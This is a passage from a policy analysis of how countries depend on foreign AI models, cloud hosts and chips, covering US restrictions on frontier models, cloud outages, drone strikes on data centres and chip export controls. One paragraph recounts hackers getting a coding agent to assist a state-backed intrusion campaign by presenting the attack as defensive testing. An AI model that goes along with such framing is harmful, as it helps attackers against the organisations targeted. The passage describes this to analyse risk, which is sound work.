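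Among businesses, Legion's is the best-documented case. It makes software that drafts court papers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion told the court that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Complaints typically describe harm in strong terms, and Legion still had access to every other Anthropic model.

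The British evidence is thinner, because it is second-hand and includes no numbers. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, the head of a software company recalls a manager at a large cloud provider telling him that many organisations had "silent failures" that weekend. They had set their automated systems to use the newest Anthropic model, and when that model disappeared, the systems did not switch to an older one and work stopped. This account is plausible, and the problem would be easy to fix. It also explains how losing a model that had been on sale for only three days could disrupt people's work.

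The public accounts of those weeks include no death, power cut or successful attack that the missing models would have prevented. But such harm would be hard to trace. If a hospital's security team missed a flaw in late June because it had lost its best tool, an attacker might use the flaw months later, and nobody would connect the two. Still, eighteen days without a known disaster is some evidence that the world did not yet depend on these two models for anything vital.

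It is weaker evidence about hosting in general, because the loss was small. Customers kept Claude Opus 4.8, the model to which Anthropic now sends requests that Fable 5's filters block. Most of them only had to use a model one step behind the newest for less than three weeks. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would have been a much harder test, as would an order to every American developer, for which the calculated coverage fell to 25 per cent.

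### Approval becomes routine

Something close to that second case happened to the most capable models for a few days in late June. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release, and Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Fable 5 was still shut, so two competing firms had their best models under restriction in the same week, and both restrictions came from Washington. A foreign buyer with contracts at both companies would have had no better access to frontier models than a buyer with one, though older models from each stayed available.

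The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release on 8 July. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported the following week that the government would now have to explicitly approve the lists of partners allowed to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest cyber models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary procedure.

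The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) takes this as proof that the procedure is voluntary only in name. The Center is a liberal advocacy group critical of this administration, but Kessler's answer supports its reading. The administration reportedly completed its rules in early August but did not publish them. Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that outsiders could not tell whether the rules stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies therefore have very little information for estimating the chance of another cut-off.

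Members of Congress have proposed writing such powers into law. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would let it block unsafe ones. Foreign customers could plan around a public law with stated grounds more easily than a private letter, but they would still lose a hosted model the day Washington blocked it. If the model were dangerous, the block might protect them too.

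### Microsoft's cut-offs in 2025

Hosts had withdrawn service for political reasons before June 2026. Microsoft did so in two disputes in 2025, and a third case is still contested. The customers lost mostly office software, but a supplier can withdraw a hosted model in much the same way.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies may not provide services to a person under such sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that the sanctioned official had been disconnected but denied that it had stopped or suspended its services to the court. It is not public who closed the account or on what day, but it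 happened at most three months after the sanctions. That autumn the court decided to replace its Microsoft office software with a German open-source package.

The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and Teams accounts, although neither India nor the United States had ordered it to. Microsoft, an American company, had applied European sanctions to an Indian customer on its own reading of the law. Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data, moved its staff to an Indian email provider and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the service by 30 July, about eight days after cutting it.

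No government ordered the third cut-off. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Microsoft opened a review and announced seven weeks later, on 25 September, that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. According to the *Guardian*, Unit 8200 had moved its data out within days of the first report. Advance warning can thus protect a customer that has no other buffer, but neither Nayara nor Anthropic's customers got useful warning.

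### What a host can see

A host can usually read a request as well as stop it, because it normally has to decrypt the text before the model can work on it. What the host does with the text afterwards depends on its policy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. A list of flaws in the ministry's grid software could therefore stay on a foreign company's servers for a month.

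Anthropic has shown how much a host can learn from such traffic. In September 2025 it detected a hacking campaign that used its coding agent against about thirty organisations, and it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers had got the model to help by presenting the work as defensive testing, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, but Anthropic could see their requests and recognised the attack. This helped the targeted organisations, and it would not have happened if the hackers had run downloaded weights on their own machines. But a host with this much visibility could presumably also identify the engineers who run another country's power grid.

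The host's own government may also see some of this. When the June controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify American officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show them its threat reports before publication. That does not mean handing over customers' files. But the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets the authorities demand data that an American company holds abroad, including files in a data centre in Frankfurt or Dublin.

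Hosts also see less of their customers' data than they could, by contract or by choice. Microsoft said its review of the Israeli unit relied on the company's own business records and did not look at the customer's content. Journalists, not Microsoft, had found out what was in the storage.

For most users, this is a matter of privacy and trade secrets. The list of grid flaws is different, because an enemy that obtained it could cause a blackout. It is also one of the easier things to protect, because the ministry can do that one job with downloaded weights on its own machines. The model would be somewhat weaker, but the ministry could keep renting the better one for everything else.

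### A law firm, a hospital service and a cyber-defence team

Suppose three users in a country allied to the United States each rely on an American hosted model, and an order like the one in June cuts them off. The answers to the five questions differ for each user.

| Question | Law firm | Hospital service | Cyber-defence team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the function prevent or contain mass harm? | No | Yes, if many hospitals share one model | A qualified yes |
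| 2. Would harm begin before a substitute works? | No | Depends on practised fallbacks | Probably not yet |
| 3. Could a foreign party, or one fault, cause the loss everywhere? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is the loss likelier in a crisis? | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Would safety oversight go too? | No | No | Only if the team also tests models |

The law firm uses the model to draft contracts and court papers. If an order cuts off access, the firm can switch to an older model or another supplier the same day, and its lawyers can still write the documents themselves. It might miss a deadline and lose a client. A start-up like Legion, whose whole product depends on such a model, could go bankrupt. That would hurt its owners, but the harm would be entirely economic.

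For hospitals, the answer to question 1 depends on how many of them share the model. A single hospital that uses it to write discharge letters is like the law firm. A national service that runs emergency triage or dose warnings in every hospital through the same foreign host passes question 1, because no unaffected neighbour could help. An order that covered only the newest models might not affect that service, since a careful health service would keep using a version it had already tested on its own patients.

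An order covering the supplier's whole range would also affect the careful service, which would then wait longer because it would want to test the replacement too. Suppose the wait is three weeks and nurses can do the checks safely on paper for four days. That leaves 17 days uncovered. If the nurses rehearse and can manage for a month, there is no gap. So losing the same contract with the same American company could be a nuisance in one country and a danger to life in another. Accidental outages, which are far more common than orders, test the same fallbacks.

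The cyber-defence team is the hardest to judge. Suppose it uses Mythos 5 to search the software of power and water companies, and Mythos finds one more serious flaw a day than the best model the team could still get. (The number is invented.) The team would then miss eighteen flaws during an eighteen-day cut. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that the immediate problem is that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If the power company already has 400 known flaws waiting for repair, learning of another eighteen would change little that month. The loss matters much more if the company fixes flaws as fast as they are reported, so a country whose companies fix flaws quickly loses more from the same order.

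The team could also fall back on downloaded weights, though in July these were much weaker for this work. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 tested whether models could turn 41 recent flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for about twenty of the 41 flaws on average. It did better on a simulated company network, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps against 28.5 for the leading American models. A defender using Kimi K3 would find many of the simpler ways in and probably miss the hardest ones.

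The fourth question counts most heavily against the cyber-defence team. In a serious cyber crisis, every government would want the strongest models at the same time, and the US government would decide who got them first. It made that choice on a small scale on 26 June, when it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, but not yet to their counterparts in allied countries.

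## What cloud outages and attacks on data centres show about harm

Governments have ordered very few AI cut-offs so far, so there is little public evidence of their effects. But cloud services also fail by accident, and in March 2026 Iranian drones permanently disabled some of them. A hospital that loses a server to a software fault is in much the same position as one that loses it to a US government order. Accidents and attacks therefore show how the sudden loss of a service affects people, but not how likely a deliberate cut-off is.

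### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025 a fault in northern Virginia disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, for about fourteen and a half hours, from just before nine in the morning until late in the evening, central European time.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses programs need to reach each other. Amazon's software kept these addresses current for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services use. One component regularly drew up a new list of addresses, and three independent copies of a second component published it.

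That night one of the three copies ran unusually slowly. While it was still working through an old list, another copy published a much newer one and began deleting lists that were long out of date. The slow copy then wrote its old list over the new one, and the clean-up deleted that old list. This left the database's main address blank, and the software could not repair it. Amazon ran three copies so that the system could survive losing one, but this fault came from two copies interfering with each other and could not have happened with a single copy.

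Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but full recovery took nearly twelve more. The system that starts new rented machines had lost its connections to its servers while the database was down. It tried to reconnect to all of them at once and could not keep up. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Machines that were already running stayed on, so customers who needed new ones that day suffered most.

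The messaging service Signal was down for hours, and Amazon's own film and music streaming also failed, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. Some callers to companies that run their call centres on Amazon's software heard busy tones or dead air. For about an hour and a half, users of one Amazon data service could not log in with ordinary Amazon accounts anywhere in the world, because the software checked those accounts in Virginia, where the fault was. A German company that kept all its data in Frankfurt could therefore still have been locked out.

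Amazon gave no figure for the cost. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at between 38 million and 581 million dollars, a range that was so wide mainly because little was known. Many policies pay only after an outage has lasted a set number of hours, so insured losses leave out a lot of lost business. The outage was clearly expensive, but published accounts link no deaths to it.

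### The Optus emergency-call failure

A month earlier, on 18 September 2025, Australia's second-largest phone company, Optus, had a fault of almost the same length while upgrading a firewall. In a review that Optus later published, Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company, found at least ten mistakes. RNZ (2025) reported that Optus gave its contractor Nokia the wrong instructions, and that Nokia chose a method that shut down key equipment without redirecting calls. Ordinary calls still went through by another route, but most calls to the emergency number, 000, did not.

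Over almost fourteen hours, 605 people tried to reach emergency services through the affected equipment, and 455 of them could not get through. Early reports linked four deaths to the outage, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*, but coverage of the review put the number at two. The evidence doesn't establish that the outage caused these two deaths, because nobody can be sure that an ambulance would have saved either person.

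As a backup, a phone that can't reach 000 through its own operator should switch automatically to another route or another operator's network. Only 150 callers got through that way, 66 of them on a competitor's network, according to the passage of the review in EFTM's *Optus Triple Zero warning* (2025). Schott found the low number puzzling. One plausible reason is that switching could take 40 to 60 seconds, according to Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure*. Schott said that callers whose attempts failed heard complete silence, and someone in an emergency will probably hang up and redial before the phone has switched.

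Optus also missed early alerts, at first reported only ten affected calls, and needed thirteen hours to understand the problem, according to AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple-zero outage*. Ordinary calls were working, so the network probably looked healthy. The buffer was a few minutes at most, and Optus spent almost all of the substitution time finding out that anything needed replacing.

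The Amazon and Optus outages lasted about equally long. Amazon's disrupted companies on several continents, while Optus's blocked a relatively small number of calls. Only the Optus outage has been linked to deaths, because the calls it blocked were to emergency services.

The size of an outage still matters if we measure it by the loss of a vital function, such as emergency calls, rather than by the number of customers affected. Optus had a much bigger outage in November 2023, which cut off millions of people. According to The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review*, almost 2,700 of them tried and failed to call 000, about six times as many as in 2025.

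Two deaths are also far short of a catastrophe. At the 2025 rate, it would take more than 200,000 failed calls to cause a thousand deaths. That rate is crude because it rests on two cases, but it suggests that even an emergency number would have to fail across a whole country for days to cause that many deaths.

The supplier's nationality explains little. Optus belongs to Singapore's Singtel, and Nokia is Finnish. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports Schott's finding that Optus had lost effective control of its network operations after outsourcing critical work offshore, which is a good reason to keep maintenance of a vital system close to the people responsible for it. But an Australian contractor with the same wrong instructions could have blocked the same calls. In March 2024 a 90-minute fault disrupted the emergency call centre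 run by Telstra, an Australian company, and press reports linked that failure to a death too.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, and each region into at least three *availability zones*. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, so a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others working.

On the afternoon of 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's leader, something hit a data centre in one of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates. It started a fire, and firefighters cut the power, including the generators. AWS (2026) first reported in its public status log that "objects" had struck the building, and confirmed a day later that they were drones. About seventeen hours after the first zone failed, a second one lost power. At almost the same time, a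 drone came down close to an Amazon site in Bahrain and knocked out a zone there. According to The Stack, this was apparently the first military attack on a major cloud company's data centres.

According to the log, when the first zone failed, customers who kept copies of their systems in the other zones carried on, and Amazon's main storage service worked normally. But demand for the remaining machines rose sharply, so some customers had to wait longer or accept a different type. When the second zone failed, nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region. The storage service began failing at high rates, because Amazon had built it to survive the loss of only one zone. Well over a hundred services went down or degraded, including Bedrock, which Amazon's customers use to access AI models.

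It is harder to say how this affected people. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its app and digital platform, though it blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name Amazon. The database company MongoDB was still posting monthly updates on its damaged Gulf service in May (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). Bahrain had lost a second zone in April, and with it the whole cloud region.

On 15 September Amazon announced the permanent loss of data and resources that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in the first Emirati zone to fail. Most customers had moved out in time or had backups elsewhere. Amazon has not disclosed how many had done neither, or what they lost.

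### Why a second and a third zone did not help

Zones work well against ordinary faults. In November 2026 a fault in Amazon's Tokyo region lasted almost six hours but was mostly confined to one zone. Machines that were already running kept working, and customers could start new ones in the other two zones.

The protection depends on the zones failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three zones has a one per cent chance of failing in any year, independently of the others. At least two would fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years. Suppose also that a war occurs once in 200 years on average and that each zone has a 50 per cent chance of being destroyed in it. Half of those wars would destroy at least two zones, so war alone would cause the region to fail about once in 400 years. War would therefore account for most of the danger despite being rare,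 and adding a fourth zone nearby would do little to change that.

The data centres' guards, fences and cameras were meant to stop intruders and are no use against drones. Amazon could put the zones further apart, but its services would become slower. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that zones in one region lie within 100 kilometres of each other. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance and back in about a thousandth of a second, so a bank can wait for a second zone to confirm every payment before continuing. Frankfurt is nearly 5,000 kilometres from Dubai, so the round trip takes about fifty times as long. Most customers therefore keep distant copies that are slightly out of date, or none at all.

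Customers who could leave the region did best. Careem, a Dubai-based company best known for ride-hailing, moved to Amazon regions elsewhere overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. Others faced rules that require certain data to stay in the country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes their choice as one between losing the data to a missile at home and paying heavy fines for keeping a copy abroad. Abu Dhabi's promise that sensitive government data will never leave the emirate likewise helps protect the data from foreign courts but leaves it more exposed to Iranian drones.

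The provider's nationality did matter in this case, though in a way that people worried about being cut off usually overlook. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military (Haranas 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran was also striking Gulf states that host American bases, so a locally owned data centre might not have been safe either. But a country that hosts a foreign company's data centres may be exposed to attacks aimed at that company.

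### Ukraine moves its records abroad

Ukraine made the opposite choice in 2022. Its law had kept government data on servers inside the country until parliament changed it a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February. In the first days of the war, Amazon sent portable storage devices through Poland, and officials copied state records onto them. By the end of the year, Amazon said its cloud held about ten million gigabytes of Ukrainian tax, property, banking and other records. Microsoft also moved government systems into data centres across Europe.

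Ukraine moved government data to cloud servers abroad just in time. Microsoft reported in June 2022 that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre, and that Russian hackers had aimed data-destroying software at servers on government premises. Ukraine's ministries kept working. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services, so they are not neutral judges of how much the cloud helped, but nobody seriously disputes that the copies abroad were out of reach, because Russia would have had to bomb a NATO country to destroy them.

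Ukraine thus became safer by becoming far more dependent on American companies. It gave up protection against a cut-off in exchange for protection against missiles, an easy decision while it was under attack and had Washington's support. The same arrangement would look much worse to a country whose most likely opponent was the host country's government.

### Where the servers stand and who controls them

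A server can be located at home but run by a foreign operator, or located abroad but run by a domestic one, and there are real examples of every combination of location and operator. Arguments about sovereign AI often overlook this by treating "domestic" as a single property.

| | Domestic control | Foreign control |
|---|---|---|
| **Servers at home** | South Korea's government data centre in Daejeon, which a battery fire crippled in September 2025 | Amazon's region in the United Arab Emirates, which drones hit in March 2026 |
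| **Servers abroad** | Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which holds copies of key state databases | Ukraine's state records in American companies' European data centres since 2022 |

A server's location determines which missiles, fires and power cuts can reach it and which country's police can enter the building. Who controls the server determines who can stop the service, whose faulty software runs on it and, as Amazon found, who may want to attack it. An Emirati ministry with a system on Amazon's local servers was exposed in both ways, since Iran could destroy the building and the US government could give orders to Amazon.

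The Korean fire, which involved no foreign actor, took down more than 600 government systems. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files on a shared drive that had no backup elsewhere. Domestic control did not help because everything was in one place.

Estonia's arrangement protects against the most dangers. Estonia keeps servers in a Luxembourg data centre but controls them itself, and a treaty gives them protection similar to an embassy's. A strike on Tallinn would not damage them, and no cloud company can cut off Estonia's access. The arrangement costs more than renting cloud capacity, and it still depends on Luxembourg's electricity and goodwill.

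A government could keep a small AI fallback in the same way, with downloaded weights on its own chips in a friendly country. The gas-style coverage calculation should also count a single strike as "one party or one fault". The example country's 25 domestic units would have kept its essential functions going after an American order, but a few drones could destroy all 25 if they stood in one city.

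### How far these cases can stand in for AI

None of these cases involved an AI system that people are known to have relied on for their lives. Amazon listed Bedrock among the damaged services, but no public account describes a Gulf hospital or power company losing a model it needed. The absence of AI-related deaths is therefore weak evidence that such losses are harmless, because hospitals and grid operators may not yet have handed much work over to AI.

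Future harm could also be greater because AI is harder to evacuate than records. Ukraine could copy its files onto almost any server with free space, but a copied model is useless without specialised chips, which are in short supply. Justin Copie, whose company works with Amazon, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for AI is. If a war or an outage sent every hospital in a region looking for the same chips in the same week, they would wait much longer than Amazon's customers did after losing one zone.

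Most recorded outages are also short. They show what happens in the first day, when staff are rested and last week's data is still usable, but a cut-off for political reasons could last months. The Gulf failure did last months, but it happened during a war, so nobody can neatly separate the harm from lost servers from the harm of the bombing.

However, after the October fault, Amazon switched off the software behind it worldwide until it could fix the problem, and Optus accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations, so the same accidents are less likely to happen again. Attacks don't become rarer in this way, because attackers learn too. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026), the analyst Sam Winter-Levy predicts that strikes on data centres will become more common as AI grows more important, and not only in the Middle East.

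## Foreign chips: slow pressure on supply, and the question of remote disabling

A ban on chip sales stops a country from buying new chips, but the ones it has already installed keep working for years. An owner of foreign chips therefore has far more time to adjust than a customer of a foreign model. That would change if a supplier or its government could disable chips remotely, so an American bill on tracking exported chips matters to buyers well beyond China.

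### What a sales ban does to a country's position

In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose a country loses all access to new chips and the world's total capacity grows at that rate. The country's share of world capacity would fall to 40 per cent of its original level after one year, 16 per cent after two, and a little over 6 per cent after three. Its existing chips would still do the same work as before.

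The estimate is for sales, but the example depends on total capacity. The two have grown at similar rates lately, with Epoch AI putting the growth of total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Both rates can change. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown. If growth fell to 1.5-fold, the frozen country would keep 67 per cent of its relative position after one year and 44 per cent after two. The drop would be steeper for running AI agents, because newer chips are much better at it. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, which would leave the country with 22 per cent after one year.

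The example leaves out chips that break. If 5 per cent failed for good each year (an invented rate), the 40 and 16 per cent would become 38 and 14, a small change. Failures matter more to the example country whose 25 domestic units of AI capacity had to cover 20 units of essential work. At the same failure rate, its capacity would no longer cover that work after a little more than four years, or sooner if it gave AI more essential work in the meantime.

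The 16 per cent figure also leaves out better software, which lets the frozen country run better models on its old chips each year. Its rivals benefit too, so software does not restore the country's relative position. Whether a country should worry about the 16 per cent therefore depends on whether it is competing with anyone. A hospital's dose-warning system, for example, needs to work as well as it did last year, and patients do not die because a foreign hospital has a faster one.

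The example also assumes that everyone else keeps buying. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off leading chips to nearly every country at once, so their relative positions would stay roughly the same.

### Four years of controls on China

The longest real test began in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with weaker chips that fell just under the limits. Commerce tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly these weaker versions, according to Epoch AI. Huawei, China's main chip designer, reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B that year.

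In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the idea to the whole world with the AI Diffusion rule. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, describes its three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, France and Germany, could buy chips more or less freely. Most other countries could receive only a capped number, and about 25 states already under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. The middle tier included Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, as well as India and Switzerland.

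The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it, so nobody knows how much effect the caps would have had. Even if enforced, they would have limited only future purchases. But a Polish official planning a data centre that spring learned that an ally could ration chip sales to Poland, and four months later that it would not. Even a welcome reversal like this makes planning harder.

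Policy towards China has swung as well. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December agreed to sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a share of the revenue. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that, by late November 2026, documents showed the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned 2.4 billion dollars there last quarter from less advanced chips.

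### How far Chinese models trail

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their distance from the closed American models is a fair measure of what the controls have achieved. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a larger gap in hacking, of six to seven months in October, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a hacking gap of four to seven months in July for two earlier Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two organizations use different tests, so the October figure does not show that the gap grew again.

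A model six months behind can still do harm. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

These gaps are far smaller than the gap in chips. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, according to Epoch AI's figures of 72 and 10 per cent. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a sevenfold increase takes just over two years. If computing power alone decided how good a model was, Chinese models would trail by about two years.

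Training a leading model does not take a whole country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably goes to things other than frontier development, so a country with a modest total can still concentrate enough of it on a few training runs. A shortage affects how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve more than whether it can train a leading model.

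China also has access to more computing power than its legal chip purchases suggest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of that comes from domestic chips and from chips abroad that Chinese companies rent and use remotely. Such renting was legal in many cases and may be the largest gap in the controls. New Commerce rules on remote access, which cover Malaysia and Singapore among others, took effect in November 2026, too late to affect the models discussed here.

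Stockpiles also helped, because Chinese companies bought heavily before each tightening of the controls. DeepSeek, for example, said it had trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on 2,048 H800s, one of the reduced-performance chips that Nvidia sold legally until late 2023. But a stockpile bought in 2023 helps less each year, for the reason given in the 16 per cent example.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, of which indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 (*Diversion and resale*, 2026). Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI found in September that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Bookkeeping errors may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The Commerce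 Department's export bureau has too few staff to follow such shipments through several countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives this as a main reason Congress turned to tracking the chips themselves.

The most disputed explanation is distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it in January 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Laboratories everywhere distil their own large models into smaller ones, so the dispute is about permission.

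Distillation could explain why a follower stays close behind, since copying skills takes far fewer resources than discovering them. It might also explain why the gap is wider in hacking, where American models refuse many requests and so leave less to copy. But it can't explain everything, because the copier still needs chips to train its own model, and by Anthropic's count DeepSeek, which makes some of China's strongest models, accounted for only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges.

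Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money, and he had little reason to make the controls look effective. The controls seem to have held China back, but rented, hoarded and smuggled chips seem to have made up for much of the shortfall, and distillation has probably made up for some of the rest. A smaller country under the same controls would have no company like Huawei and fewer engineers, but it could download the models that China publishes.

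No public account links four years of these controls to a power cut or a death in China.

### What could turn a chip into a switch

An ordinary chip in a ministry's basement needs electricity and cooling to run, but not its maker's permission. Whether someone abroad could disable it depends on three technical features that people often confuse in public debate.

A *location check* establishes roughly where a chip is. The maker puts a secret key into each chip at the factory. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so the time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, a reply that takes 3 milliseconds comes from at most 300 kilometres away. If an owner registered a chip in Singapore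 but moved it to Beijing, some 4,500 kilometres away, the chip could not answer a server in Singapore in under 45 milliseconds.

Developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100s, according to Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell a chip in Singapore from one in Shenzhen, but perhaps not from one in a data centre across the strait in Malaysia.

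A location check shows the supplier, and probably the supplier's government, who has which chips and where (a panopticon effect), but it cannot stop anything by itself. If a chip turns up in the wrong place, its owner keeps it but loses the next delivery.

*Licence renewal* does have a switch in it. In such a scheme, the chip would work only while it held a valid electronic licence:

1. The maker's server issues a licence that runs for, say, 90 days, and signs it with a private key.
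2. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key inside it, and starts a countdown.
3. Before the countdown ends, the owner asks for a new licence, and the server decides whether to grant it.
4. If no valid licence arrives in time, the chip slows down or stops.

Nvidia already sells software that works in roughly this way, for dividing one GPU among several virtual machines. The software slows down when it cannot reach a licence server, though customers can run that server themselves. Some researchers favour building licences into the chips to enforce limits on AI development. For a dependent country, licences would replace a buffer of years with one of at most 90 days. An owner who renewed every day would always have close to 90 days left when an order came, while one who waited until the last moment would have 45 on average. If replacing the chips with another maker's and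 rewriting the software took a year, even the owner who renewed daily would face a gap of 275 days.

Chip makers already practice *firmware signing*. They use a private key to sign each version of the firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's internal controllers, and the chip will not load a version without a valid signature. This keeps hackers from installing their own firmware, but it also keeps the owner from writing a replacement or easily finding out everything the signed version does. A supplier could sign a version that disabled the chips, but an owner could decline to install it and keep the old one. The real danger would be a disabling function already hidden in the firmware, triggered by a date or a command.

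### China's charge against the H20

This last possibility became a diplomatic dispute on 31 July 2025. Two weeks after Washington had let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the chip. The regulator published no technical evidence, but cited a call by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips and American experts who, it said, had described Nvidia's location and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

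Nvidia denied the charge, and within a week its chief security officer published a statement summed up in the words "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." He argued mainly that a built-in switch would be a permanent vulnerability, because any hacker who found it could use it. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

Both sides had an interest in their claims. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, and Nvidia wanted to keep a market worth billions. Using a hidden switch even once would ruin sales of American chips everywhere, which is a strong reason to doubt that one exists but a weaker reason to assume that nobody would ever want one. Later evidence is about what could be built, not what the H20 contained. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in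 November 2026 the congressman Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could build the kind of tracking lawmakers wanted. Nvidia's trade association had called the same measures potentially infeasible in March.

### The bills in Congress

The bill is the Chip Security Act, which lawmakers of both parties introduced in May 2025. On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connects the sudden progress to a spy scandal over which Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling Nvidia chips into China.

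As Faisal describes them, the three bills work at different points:

| Bill | What it would do | Effect on a buyer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales to China and other "countries of concern" of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, for at least 18 months, and restrict their remote use | Stops the flow, not the stock |
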